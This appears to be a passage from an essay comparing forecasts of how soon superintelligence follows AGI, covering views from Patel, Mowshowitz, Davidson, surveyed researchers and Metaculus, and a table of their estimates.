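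Patel changed his mind over about three months. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field will follow soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. METR's report and figures from AI companies influenced him. At OpenAI, for example, daily use by the tenth of researchers who used AI agents most rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

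The results in mathematics also influenced Patel. He argues that AI's recent strengths, persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, are worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians most want to understand their subject, and a long list of solved conjectures may not give them that understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that work and need very little theory. Patel reports that his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

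This is a good reason to think that AI research doesn't need the deepest kind of creativity. But progress in AI research may be less sudden than it was in mathematics, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a new training method may take thousands of chips.

Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that equals the best experts in every field, which is only slightly above AGI as defined here. His forecast is therefore mostly about how soon AGI will arrive. He expects the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything to be short, but AI would still have to become far better than the best experts after that.

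Mowshowitz was less impressed by METR's report. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but thinks people should have moved them months ago because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Davidson seems right to be cautious about what the report implies for the period after automation, because METR measured progress made by people and AI together.

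### Definitions or beliefs?

The table gives the forecasts that cover a period ending in superintelligence.

| Forecaster | Date | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | Greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
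| Davidson | 2023 | AI does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional | Very significantly surpasses people at nearly all of them | Under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo | Dec 2025 | Automated Coder | Twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional | Median 1.5 years |
| Lifland | Dec 2025 | Automated Coder | Same as Kokotajlo | Median 2 years |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | Median 28 months |

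The last four estimates differ mainly because they start from different milestones. If weak AGI arrived in September 2027, the Automated Coder in January 2028, AGI in March 2029 and superintelligence in December 2029, superintelligence would come 27 months after weak AGI, 23 months after the Automated Coder and 9 months after AGI. These figures are close to the Metaculus median, Lifland's median and Davidson's guess, so all three could be correct at once.

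Davidson and the AI researchers really do disagree. The researchers' starting point is at least as high as his, which should make their interval shorter, but they gave only a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years. Their question covered physical work as well as thinking, and making robots vastly better at plumbing might take longer than making AI vastly better at law. But that seems unlikely to explain the difference between less than one year and perhaps twenty.

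Much of the disagreement is probably about how much AI would speed up its own development. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents whether it was broadly correct to argue that AI doing nearly all research would make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely to be correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. Davidson's guess depends on a similar speed-up.

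Recent forecasting errors give some reason to put less weight on the researchers' longer intervals. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But these forecasts were about how soon AI would reach particular abilities. No forecaster has a track record on the time from AGI to superintelligence, and someone who is wrong about when AGI will arrive could still be right about that interval.
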